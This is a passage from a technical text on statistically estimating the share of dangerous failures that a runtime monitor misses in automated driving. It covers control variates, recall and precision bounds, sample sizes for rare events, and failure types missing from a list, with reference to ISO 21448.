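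These experiments measured distances, driving errors and task scores. The correlation could be much lower for a monitor's alarms. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that simulated evaluations need to be checked against paired real outcomes.

### When undetected failures are very rare

A developer without a list of natural failures can apply control variates to hours of driving instead. For each hour, the developer records whether an undetected dangerous failure happened in reality and whether one happened in a simulation of the same hour. Dividing the estimated rate of undetected dangerous failures by the rate of all dangerous failures gives the share that the monitor misses.

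Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, calculated the benefit of such predictions for rare power failures, and their result holds for any rare yes-or-no event. If the average prediction is known exactly, the remaining variance approaches

1 − recall × precision

Recall is the share of real events that the simulation predicts, and precision is the share of its predictions that come true. If a simulation of undetected failures has 60 percent recall and 50 percent precision, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent.

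Estimating the rate of a rare event to within 10 percent requires about 400 observed events. If one undetected failure occurs per 10,000 hours, observing 400 takes 4 million hours of driving. The simulation in this example would reduce that to 2.8 million hours.

The benefit disappears unless false predictions become rarer along with the real events. Suppose real undetected failures occur in one hour out of 10,000, and the simulation reproduces all of them but also wrongly produces one in one hour out of 1,000. There are then ten false predictions for each correct one, so precision is about 9 percent and the variance falls by at most about 9 percent. The simulation is nearly useless for this purpose even though it is right in 99.9 percent of hours.

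### Failure types missing from the list

Synthetic failures can represent only types that somebody has thought of. A developer can limit the share of other types by writing the list first and then checking natural failures against it. If unlisted types make up a share u of natural failures, the probability that all n failures in a random sample belong to listed types is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

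u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 failures, u is 4.9 percent. If the monitor detected none of the unlisted failures, the reweighted coverage could fall from 85 percent to about 81 percent.

This restriction is severe for claims of high coverage. To claim 99 percent coverage without assuming that the monitor detects failures of unlisted types, a developer has to show that those types account for less than 1 percent of failures. This takes 299 natural failures, all of listed types, which is as many as a direct test of the monitor would need if it missed none. Synthetic failures cannot reduce this number. The developer can reuse the classified failures to assess several monitors, but only for the same network, because retraining may change how it fails.

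ISO 21448, a standard on hazards caused by the limitations of automated driving functions, requires test data that approximate the real world well. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) points out that the standard gives no practical guidance on collecting such data. The paper accepts that some types of defect will remain unknown when a system enters service, and suggests using the failures that the monitor misses to measure the remaining risk and help build the next test set. This requires the car to have a way of recording failures even when the monitor raises no alarm.
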